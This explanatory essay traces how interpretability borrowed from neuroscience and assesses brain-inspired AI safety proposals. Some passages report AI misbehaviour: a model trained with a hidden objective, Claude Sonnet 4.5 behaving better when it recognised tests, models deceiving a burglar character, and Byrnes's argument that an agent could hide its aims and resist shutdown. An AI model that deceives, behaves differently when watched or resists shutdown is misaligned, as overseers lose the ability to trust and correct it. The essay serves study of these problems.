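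Interpretability research occasionally suggests a similarity between artificial networks and brains. Olah and colleagues found artificial neurons that respond when one side of a small area contains fine detail and the other is smooth, which helps to separate an object from a blurred background. Some neuroscientists suggested that brains might contain such cells too. In 2023 Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported neurons in the visual cortex of mice that seem to detect such boundaries.

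### One neuron, one meaning

Olah and colleagues usually started with single neurons, an approach with a long history in neuroscience. In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed that each neuron in the higher sensory areas stands for something specific, so that the activity of a few cells could describe a scene. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a famous example, a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else.

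Engineers found similar units in artificial networks. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network on unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats' faces. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for all 4,096 units together.

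These examples show that selective units exist, but not that networks depend on them more than on other units. Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They used an index that neuroscientists apply to cells:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activity for the image class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

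Morcos and colleagues silenced units and measured how much the network's performance fell. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the drop. In early layers, silencing the more selective units tended to do less harm, and in later layers selectivity and harm were unrelated. Networks that relied less on any single unit did better on new images.

Other researchers questioned what silencing one unit at a time can show, because if two units do the same important job, removing either one changes little. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units, but when they removed many units together, selectivity seemed to help. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by changing how selective the units became during training. Lowering selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, while performance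 fell quickly as selectivity rose.

By then neuroscientists were also moving away from Barlow's idea. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures, such as a particular picture at a particular stage of a task. This makes it easier for other cells to respond to specific combinations.

Some neurons in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle to interpreting the network. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them could stand for 25 different relationships.

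They explained these neurons by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With $n$ neurons there are $n(n-1)/2$ such pairs, or nearly 50 million for 10,000 neurons. The drawback is interference. If a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons are active, including the pair that means "bread". The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

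Early measurements on language models were discouraging. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of work from 2022, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 35 per cent of neurons, or 60 per cent in models with a different activation function. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron wasn't a natural unit for human understanding. In its small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

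The usual response was to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts. It approximates a layer's activity $x$ as a sum of fixed patterns across the neurons:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a pattern, $f_i$ (never negative) is how strongly it is present, and $\hat{x}$ is the approximation. There are usually many more patterns than neurons, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. Each pattern with a nonzero $f_i$ should then correspond to one concept. Researchers no longer treated neurons as the units of meaning, but they still expected each concept to have its own unit.

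### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 programme, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. The paper reexamined the main evidence for superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog detectors. If the network stored "car" in that combination, later neurons should read the combination, but Cammarata found none that did.

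Cammarata attributes the other mixtures in InceptionV1 mostly to its architecture. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that small networks will pack unrelated concepts together.

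Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron had developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

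As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from a Qwen model that routes each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen groups, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, therefore account for most of the model's predictive performance.

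Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish random text from passages in which a neuron fired with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a vague description such as "American politics" might be enough to pass it. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

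Anthropic's contribution was to look at what a neuron does as well as what excites it. A neuron in a language model always adds the same list of numbers, $w$, to the model's running representation of the text, $x$, and only the amount $a$ varies:

$$x \leftarrow x + a\,w$$

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Among the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

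Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), a separate group, reached a compatible result by tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that circuits described in terms of neurons were as sparse as those described in terms of sparse autoencoder units. If this holds, it may not be worth training a sparse autoencoder to trace circuits.

The reversal is consistent with the results of Morcos and colleagues, who tested whether a unit's preference for one class of image predicts its importance. The newer studies are about whether people can describe what a neuron does, and a neuron can be easy to describe but unimportant.

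Being able to interpret each neuron also doesn't make the whole model interpretable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is too many for anyone to follow on each token.

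### The Donkey Kong transistor

Computer chips are a good test of whether neuroscience methods can explain a system from its parts, because every part of a chip is easy to describe. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari video game console. It has 3,510 transistors of the type they studied, and engineers know what each one does. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

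For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. They counted a game as working if the system drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | About 1,565 |

The chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers. If Donkey Kong needs a certain circuit while starting and the other games don't, damage to that circuit will stop only Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who found 186 transistors that were each necessary for only one game might therefore wrongly conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. The lesion result correctly shows which of the tested games use each transistor, but a fourth game might well use it too.

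Recording from transistors was no more informative. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared the rate of switching with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, although none of the examples they show has any direct role in setting it. The complete wiring diagram made it possible to simulate the chip but didn't explain how the chip worked. An analysis of the wiring found several "types" of transistor, although physically there is only one.

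Joshua Brown had made a similar point with a parable in 2014. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems all have damage to the video card. The finding is true and useful for repairs, but it doesn't explain how a video card works.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from their chip, which differs from both brains and neural networks. Disabling one transistor often stopped every game, whereas a large network usually survives losing one neuron. But their main suggestion applies directly to language models. They think the lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had been repeating one simple operation instead of starting a whole game. Interpretability researchers can come close to this with pairs of prompts that differ in only one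 respect.

### Finding a function in the wrong place

Even with such prompts, researchers experimenting on networks can attribute a function to the wrong part. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, a 2026 essay on how neuroscience and machine learning are exchanging methods, presents several of these results as a warning to both fields.

In activation patching, researchers record a network's activity on one input and insert it while the network processes another. If the output changes to match the first input, they usually conclude that the patched part carries the relevant information. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this inference can fail when researchers patch a combination of units.

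Suppose a network has to say whether John or Mary received a gift. Unit A is 1 for John and −1 for Mary, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit B would make the network say "Mary" if it were −1, but it is 0 on every real input. Other units do the actual work. A researcher now takes a sentence about John and patches in the activity from a sentence about Mary, but only along the direction that combines A and B equally, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

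$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{John}} + \big[v \cdot (x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}})\big]\, v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

Unit B is now −1, so the network outputs "Mary". This direction appears to store the name, even though A has no effect on the answer and B normally carries no information. A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily pick out a combination like this. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that networks may in fact spread information this way, so an apparent illusion may sometimes be part of the mechanism. To tell whether it is, researchers have to check what the patched units do on ordinary inputs.

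In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the layers where a language model stores facts. They scrambled the model's representation of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see which restorations brought back the correct answer. They identified certain middle layers this way, and editing weights there made the model place the tower in Rome. Edits can also succeed in places where such a search finds nothing.

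In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared the search for where a model stores a fact with edits to that fact, and found that the search results were almost useless for predicting which layer to edit. Edits often worked just as well in layers where the search had found little. This makes sense, because an edit only has to override the old answer somewhere on the way to the output. A successful edit had seemed to confirm where the fact was stored, but it is weak evidence of that.

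Ablation, which means disabling part of a network, can understate that part's importance if other parts can take over its job. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified 26 attention heads involved in the task, including some that copy the right name into the answer. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, others that had contributed little took over much of the job. The brain can also compensate for damage, but it usually takes days or months, while the network did so immediately and without further training.

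To catch every backup, researchers would have to silence combinations of parts. The chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and 7.2 billion groups of three. A system with $n$ parts has $2^n$ combinations, about a million for 20 parts and more than the atoms in the observable universe for 300. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in the worst case, and that approximating the answer often doesn't help.

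A worst-case result means that no efficient method works on every possible network, but trained networks are not arbitrary. The Transmitter therefore goes too far in calling such barriers "insurmountable". Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems that are intractable in the same sense. Still, the proofs mean that researchers can't assume a circuit is complete just because their search found no more parts.

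A more basic worry is that the methods may find structure where there is none. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" spots in its brain. A scan contains thousands of small volumes, and if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 50,000 volumes will produce about 50 false alarms. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, much as neuroscientists learned to correct for multiple comparisons.

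### What safety work has gained

These methods have helped with audits even though nobody fully understands a large model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders and partly by searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. Because the researchers planted the objective, the exercise shows that the tools can help but doesn't show how often they would find a problem that arose by accident.

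Before launching Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal representations related to the idea that a situation was a test. When they suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, which the researchers could not have learned from its answers alone.

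By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially towards research that could help safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The reasons for the shift include the growth of reasoning that models do not write out and the need to investigate incidents, including some in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems.

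In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap use single neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

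The same study shows how the idea that abilities sit in places can mislead developers. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, for example about cyberattacks, and they do lower its test scores. But most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. As with a lesion, losing the behaviour doesn't prove that the ability is gone. A developer who assumes it does could release a model whose dangerous knowledge an attacker can restore.

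The search for the right units has also taken a lot of work and money. *The Story So Far* estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into the field. In 2025, according to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits that Anthropic's tools found for a prompt of only tens of words. That year a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and gave research on the autoencoders a lower priority.

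Neuroscience doesn't deserve all the blame for this. If Cammarata is right, researchers gave up too soon on the neuron as a unit of meaning, the idea they had borrowed, and much of the effort on sparse autoencoders was therefore unnecessary. The assumption that has held up worse is that a whole ability, such as recalling a fact, has a location that researchers can find with one intervention and remove with another. Neuroscientists had reasons to doubt this about brains long before anyone applied it to a language model.

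## Safety proposals that start from the brain

Interpretability researchers can borrow a method from neuroscience without claiming that networks resemble brains, but some proposals for making AI safe depend on a resemblance. In these proposals, researchers start from something that seems to make people honest, kind or hard to fool, and try to build a version of it into a machine. If their account of the brain is wrong, the proposal may fail, or it may work for some other reason.

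| Proposal | Claim about brains | What engineers would do | Step that links them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-other overlap | People whose brains respond to others' pain much as to their own are kinder and lie less | Train a model to process text about itself and about others alike | Overlap will make a model honest too |
| Brain-like AI safety | Innate circuits supply the rewards for a brain that otherwise learns nearly everything | Write a reward function that leads to kindness | Future AI will learn as brains do, so its reward will shape its motives |
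| Active inference | Brains act to make their predictions come true | Build agents that predict good outcomes and act to bring them about | An agent that predicts what people want will act on it cautiously |
| NeuroAI roadmap | The way brains are built makes people robust and cooperative | Copy selected features, or train AI on brain recordings | The safe behaviour will come with the features |

### Self-other overlap

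Some of the brain areas that respond when people are in pain also respond when they watch someone else in pain. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on theories that treat this overlap as the basis of empathy. It cites studies of extreme altruists, such as people who had given a kidney to a stranger. These people showed more overlap in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, while people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in response to pain. Separate research found that altruists lie less when a lie would hurt someone.

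The evidence links overlap to altruism in some people and altruism to honesty in others, so it doesn't show that increasing a person's overlap would make them more honest.

The training method uses pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model intends to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. The other prompt is the same except that a burglar called Bob takes the model's place. The researchers run both through the network and compare the activity in one layer:

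$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$. If three units have activities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 for the model and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 for Bob, then $D$ is (0.16 + 0.36 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. Training adjusts the weights to lower $D$, without specifying which answer the model should give.

In the test, the model plays a character who shares a house with Bob and wants to steal an expensive object. Only that character knows which room holds the expensive object and which holds a cheap one. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model names the room with the cheap one.

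| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The fall is large, and the models lost little general conversational ability. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests this ability, dropped by less than half a point out of 10 for the two larger models and did not drop for Mistral.

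It is less clear that the models became more honest. A thief choosing a room for itself would pick the one with the valuable object. A model that treats Bob's case like its own will name that room to Bob, which in this test is also the honest answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having Bob ask where the cheap object is. An honest model would name the cheap object's room, but a model that had only learned to name the valuable object's room would not.

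Mistral's results also raise doubts about the word "deception". With two rooms to choose from, a model that answered at random would deceive Bob half the time. When the researchers changed the question from which room the model would "recommend" to which it would "mention", Mistral's rate before training was 53.6 per cent. When they also changed the burglar's name and the wording of the goal, it was 40.4 per cent. Training reduced these rates to about 2 and 5 per cent, but neither had been much above chance, so the model had shown little sign of deceiving Bob before training. The starting rate also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract of the workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives 95.2 per cent for the same model.

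If overlap produces honesty, models should become less deceptive as their overlap grows. Carauleanu and colleagues checked this by measuring the difference between self and other across the MLP layers (the layers between the attention layers). This difference fell in Mistral and CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, although Gemma's deceptive answers fell by more than 90 percentage points. The team then measured Gemma's attention layers instead and found a fall from 11 to 7.67. But they had applied the training loss to the output of an attention layer, so we would expect a fall there.

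A second experiment used two simulated agents moving in a flat space. The blue agent could tell the goal from a decoy, but the red agent couldn't and tended to follow blue. The researchers first rewarded blue for luring red to the decoy. They then added overlap training while keeping that reward, and blue went back to heading almost straight for the goal, much like an agent with no incentive to deceive.

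Here "self" meant a situation with the red agent out of range, and "other" meant the same situation with the red agent nearby. Making the two alike teaches the blue agent to act as if red weren't there. If blue ignores red, it can't lure red anywhere, but it also can't help red or avoid hitting it. Removing red's position from blue's inputs would probably have had a similar effect.

Erasing the difference between self and other also causes trouble in ordinary use. For example, a user who asks an assistant for a sandwich doesn't want it to make one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether their models could still say where Bob thought an object was when he had seen it somewhere else. After training, two models scored 100 per cent and CalmeRys scored 95.2 per cent. This is reassuring about beliefs, but the test didn't cover whose wishes the model acts on, which is the problem in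 the sandwich example. The researchers propose adding a loss term that preserves useful distinctions, as they did for the simulated agents.

The best argument for overlap training is that it changes the model's internal activity directly instead of rewarding honest-looking answers, which a capable model could learn to produce while its aims stayed hidden. However, a model that can reason about itself will still distinguish itself from Bob, and might use that distinction in situations unlike the training prompts.

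Transfer to new situations was mixed even in the first study. In a story about a treasure hunt, training eliminated deceptive answers in the two larger models, but Mistral still answered deceptively 99.7 per cent of the time. WynnWillow asked in *WynnWillow's Shortform* (2026) whether anyone had pursued the idea, and another LessWrong user listed several follow-ups. The latest was an August 2026 post whose title reports less deception at scale but adds that "generalization remains uneven".

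None of these results depends on the neuroscience. If the theories of empathy turned out to be wrong, the same training would still produce the same answers about burglars, but we would lose the main reason to expect the effect to extend to honesty in general. That expectation needs its own evidence, including a comparison with models given ordinary training on honest answers.

### An AI with innate drives

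In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, asks what would happen if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the brain's principles of learning. AGI here means AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. In the talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes says AGI will very likely be built this way, but his argument requires only that this is plausible enough to plan for.

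According to *Two subsystems* (2026), the third post in Byrnes's series, more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". This Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits come from the genome. It controls some reactions directly and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. On this view, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms, but their brainstems reward different things, such as burying nuts for squirrels and gaining status for people.

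Byrnes supports the division with the example of mice, which run away from a dark shape expanding overhead because it may be a diving bird. Evolution can't have connected this reaction to particular cells in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns what its cells represent and the genome doesn't determine which of them will come to detect birds. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own, cruder visual system, and it has one in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem.

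If engineers built an AI this way, they would have to write its reward function. Byrnes expects them to include drives that intelligence requires, such as curiosity, and others that suit their purposes, such as increasing a company's bank balance. They would probably leave out the drives behind guilt, love and fairness, because nobody knows how those work. Byrnes cites highly capable sociopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't require these drives. An AI without them could understand human feelings well and still not care about those feelings.

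Developers currently correct bad rewards by training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off and trying again. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that this will stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. It might then hide its aims until its developers can no longer stop it. Raising it in a controlled setting wouldn't solve the problem, because a brain-like AI would keep learning after release, much as children change after they leave home.

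Byrnes acknowledges that the neuroscience is disputed. Computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly broadly agree that the cortex learns from scratch. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think that evolution built specialised abilities into it. Others compare the cortex at birth to a pretrained network. The theory also resembles the discredited "triune brain" model, in which a mammal's brain grew on top of a reptile's. Byrnes rejects that history and says the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

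Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work "a remarkable synthesis". Its author already held similar views, having proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions.

The warning would be largely unaffected if Byrnes were wrong about the cortex, because it depends only on an AI that learns from reward and plans well. Byrnes points out that a game-playing program whose reward is always zero learns nothing and doesn't start fighting for justice. The warning also doesn't require dopamine to follow the temporal-difference algorithm exactly.

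Byrnes's proposed remedy is more open to doubt. He wants researchers to work out how human social instincts arise from innate circuits and then write something similar for AI. This is feasible only if the circuits are fairly simple and can be separated from what the cortex contributes. If Pinker is right, an AI with a faithful copy of the hypothalamus could still lack much of what makes people care about one another. Byrnes's other suggestion, a research field devoted to designing reward functions, would be useful whether or not Pinker is right.

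Copying human drives may also be unnecessary. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, a developer would need the AI to obey reliably only in a limited set of situations, which could be easier than making it compassionate.

Byrnes considers language models off topic for his series. In the new version, he attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitating people, and thinks this is also why they tend to follow instructions in a common-sense way. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that, without a conceptual breakthrough, a different kind of AI will replace them and pursue its goals with "callous indifference" to human life. Besides the neuroscience, that prediction depends on what companies decide to build and whether anyone solves the problem of reward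 in time.

The contrast between imitators and reward-seekers is also less sharp than it was when Byrnes began the series in 2022. Developers now also train language models extensively with reinforcement learning, which makes Byrnes's concerns about reward more relevant to these models, even though they have no hypothalamus. If their past good behaviour came from imitation, it is now a weaker guide to how they will behave in future.

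### Active inference

In predictive coding, the brain revises its predictions to fit what it senses. Active inference, Karl Friston's theory, adds that the brain can also act to change what it senses. Someone who predicts a warm room and finds it cold can revise the prediction or turn on the heating. The theory therefore treats a preference as a kind of prediction that the agent acts to make true.

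The agent tries to minimise a quantity called free energy:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big]$$

The first term measures how surprising the observation $o$ is under the agent's model. The second measures how far the agent's beliefs $q(s)$ about the state of the world are from the best conclusion its model allows. It can't be negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprise. The agent lowers $F$ by improving its beliefs or by seeking less surprising observations.

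*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), which Friston co-wrote, uses these terms to define concepts that safety researchers need. It defines an agent's well-being as $\ln p(o)$, the log evidence for its model, and harm as the negative of that. An AI is aligned with you if its behaviour is probable under your model of the world, which in this theory includes how you think things should go.

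The paper also says that the theory makes agents cautious. When choosing a plan, the agent considers its risk, which is the mismatch between the outcomes it expects, $q(o)$, and those it prefers, $p(o)$:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_o q(o) \ln \frac{q(o)}{p(o)}$$

Suppose an agent controls the heating in a building and has two plans:

| Outcome | Preferred probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
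| Comfortable room | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Cold room | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Fire | 0.001 | 0 | 0.03 |
| **Risk** | | 0.001 | 0.175 |

Plan B makes the room comfortable more often, but the agent chooses plan A because the formula heavily penalises outcomes with very low preferred probabilities. This caution is sensible, but it depends on those probabilities, which somebody has to supply. If they were 0.95 for comfort, 0.01 for cold and 0.04 for fire, plan A's risk would be 0.18 and plan B's 0.01, and the agent would choose plan B, which sometimes burns the building down. Choosing the probabilities is therefore another form of Byrnes's problem of writing the reward function.

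Treating preferences as predictions also creates a problem for the definition of well-being. A tenant may have learned to expect the lift to be broken nine times out of ten. Finding it broken gives a log evidence of $\ln 0.9$, or −0.11, while finding it working gives $\ln 0.1$, or −2.3. Taken literally, the definition implies that the working lift does more harm. A defender could reasonably reply that the tenant's model should also include how lifts ought to behave. But an AI would then have to separate the tenant's wishes from the tenant's forecasts, and learning what people want is already one of the hard parts of alignment.

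Engineers have built working systems on these ideas. In 2025 Conor Heins and colleagues at VERSES, a company whose chief scientist is Friston, presented AXIOM, which learned simple video games within 10,000 steps of play. This result is evidence of efficient learning, not of safety. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) is closer to a safety application. It uses a risk measure based on free energy to study groups of agents with gatekeepers. Such a gatekeeper could be useful even if no brain minimises free energy, provided its model of the situation is accurate and its preferences are sound.

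Critics of the wider theory, the free energy principle, complain that it fits almost anything. In 2020 Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg described a Watt governor, the spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, as performing active inference. A description that fits both a governor and a person can't explain what makes the person trustworthy. Friston has said that the principle can't be falsified, and compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics.

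Another criticism is almost the opposite. In 2022 Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge and colleagues examined the mathematical conditions behind the principle in simple linear systems and found that they held only in a narrow range of cases. This criticism concerns when the equations strictly apply, whereas the earlier one concerns how freely an observer can describe a system as making inferences.

Supporters can fairly answer that people should test specific models built with the principle, not the principle itself. But then the case for safety must also rest on those models. Neither the principle nor the theory's origin as an account of the brain would give any extra reason to trust an agent.

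### The NeuroAI roadmap

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review a much wider range of ideas. They begin by observing that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they often cooperate and cope well with unfamiliar situations. They admit that people also wage war and favour their own groups, so they recommend copying particular features of the brain instead of whole human minds.

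The roadmap assesses eight proposals. The last column below sets out what each needs to be true of brains.

| Proposal | Hoped-for benefit | What has to be true of brains |
|---|---|---|
| Model sensory systems and copy how they work | AI that is harder to fool | Brains resist inputs that fool networks |
| Simulate brains and bodies from recordings | A simulated mind with safe habits | Recordings capture what produces those habits |
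| Simulate brains in biophysical detail | The same | The relevant details are ones that researchers can measure |
| Scale up Bayesian models of thinking | Human-like reasoning that is easier to check | People reason roughly as these models do |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Better performance in unfamiliar situations | Brain activity adds useful information to ordinary training data |
| Recreate the pressures of evolution | Built-in limits on behaviour | Those pressures produced people's restraint |
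| Infer the brain's reward functions | Goals closer to human ones | Researchers can identify the rewards from data |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Better oversight | Nothing |

Even the first of these assumptions is uncertain. People rarely mistake a panda for a gibbon, but in 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues reported that networks trained to resist images altered to fool them may already be as robust as neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Brain-inspired parts can still help, as Joel Dapello and colleagues showed in 2020 when they made image classifiers harder to fool by putting a simulation of the primary visual cortex at the front. Random noise in the simulated cells contributed to the improvement, and engineers can add noise without knowing any neuroscience.

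Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to infer the brain's objectives. One approach is to test which training objective produces networks that best match brain recordings, but Brain-Score results have levelled off. Across nine sets of visual recordings, the team found almost no progress in six years. They suggest that the models are too similar, the tests don't distinguish well between them, and the scores are noisy.

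Rewards are also hard to identify because they change. A drink is rewarding to a thirsty person but not once they have drunk enough, and what people find rewarding varies with age and company. Mineault and colleagues see a possible benefit in giving an AI rewards that fade as it gets more of something. Such an AI would have less reason to turn the whole world into paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment.

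The best-understood example of a learned standard comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire more when its singing sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. The comparison comes from brain areas involved in remembering the tutor. This suggests one way a culturally acquired value could enter an innate reward system. It also complicates any plan to copy only the innate part. The roadmap describes Byrnes's proposal as a valuable synthesis but doesn't evaluate it separately.

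Mineault and colleagues rate interpretability more favourably, though they suspect researchers may already have adopted most of what neuroscience can offer. They think the greater benefit may now come from using tools developed for artificial networks to study the brain.

The roadmap identifies a shortage of data and tools as the main obstacle. The number of neurons that researchers can record doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, over seven years electrode recordings would grow about 2.5-fold, imaging about 21-fold and AI computing at least 300-fold. The roadmap recommends large projects over roughly that period, including better neural interfaces, recordings of natural behaviour, virtual animals and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. For ordinary academic research,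 it favours using brain data to improve robustness, developing interpretability tools and creating benchmarks for human-like representations.

Such projects would be valuable to neuroscience whatever happens in AI. Their weakness as a safety plan is that developers will make important decisions about advanced AI before most of the results arrive.

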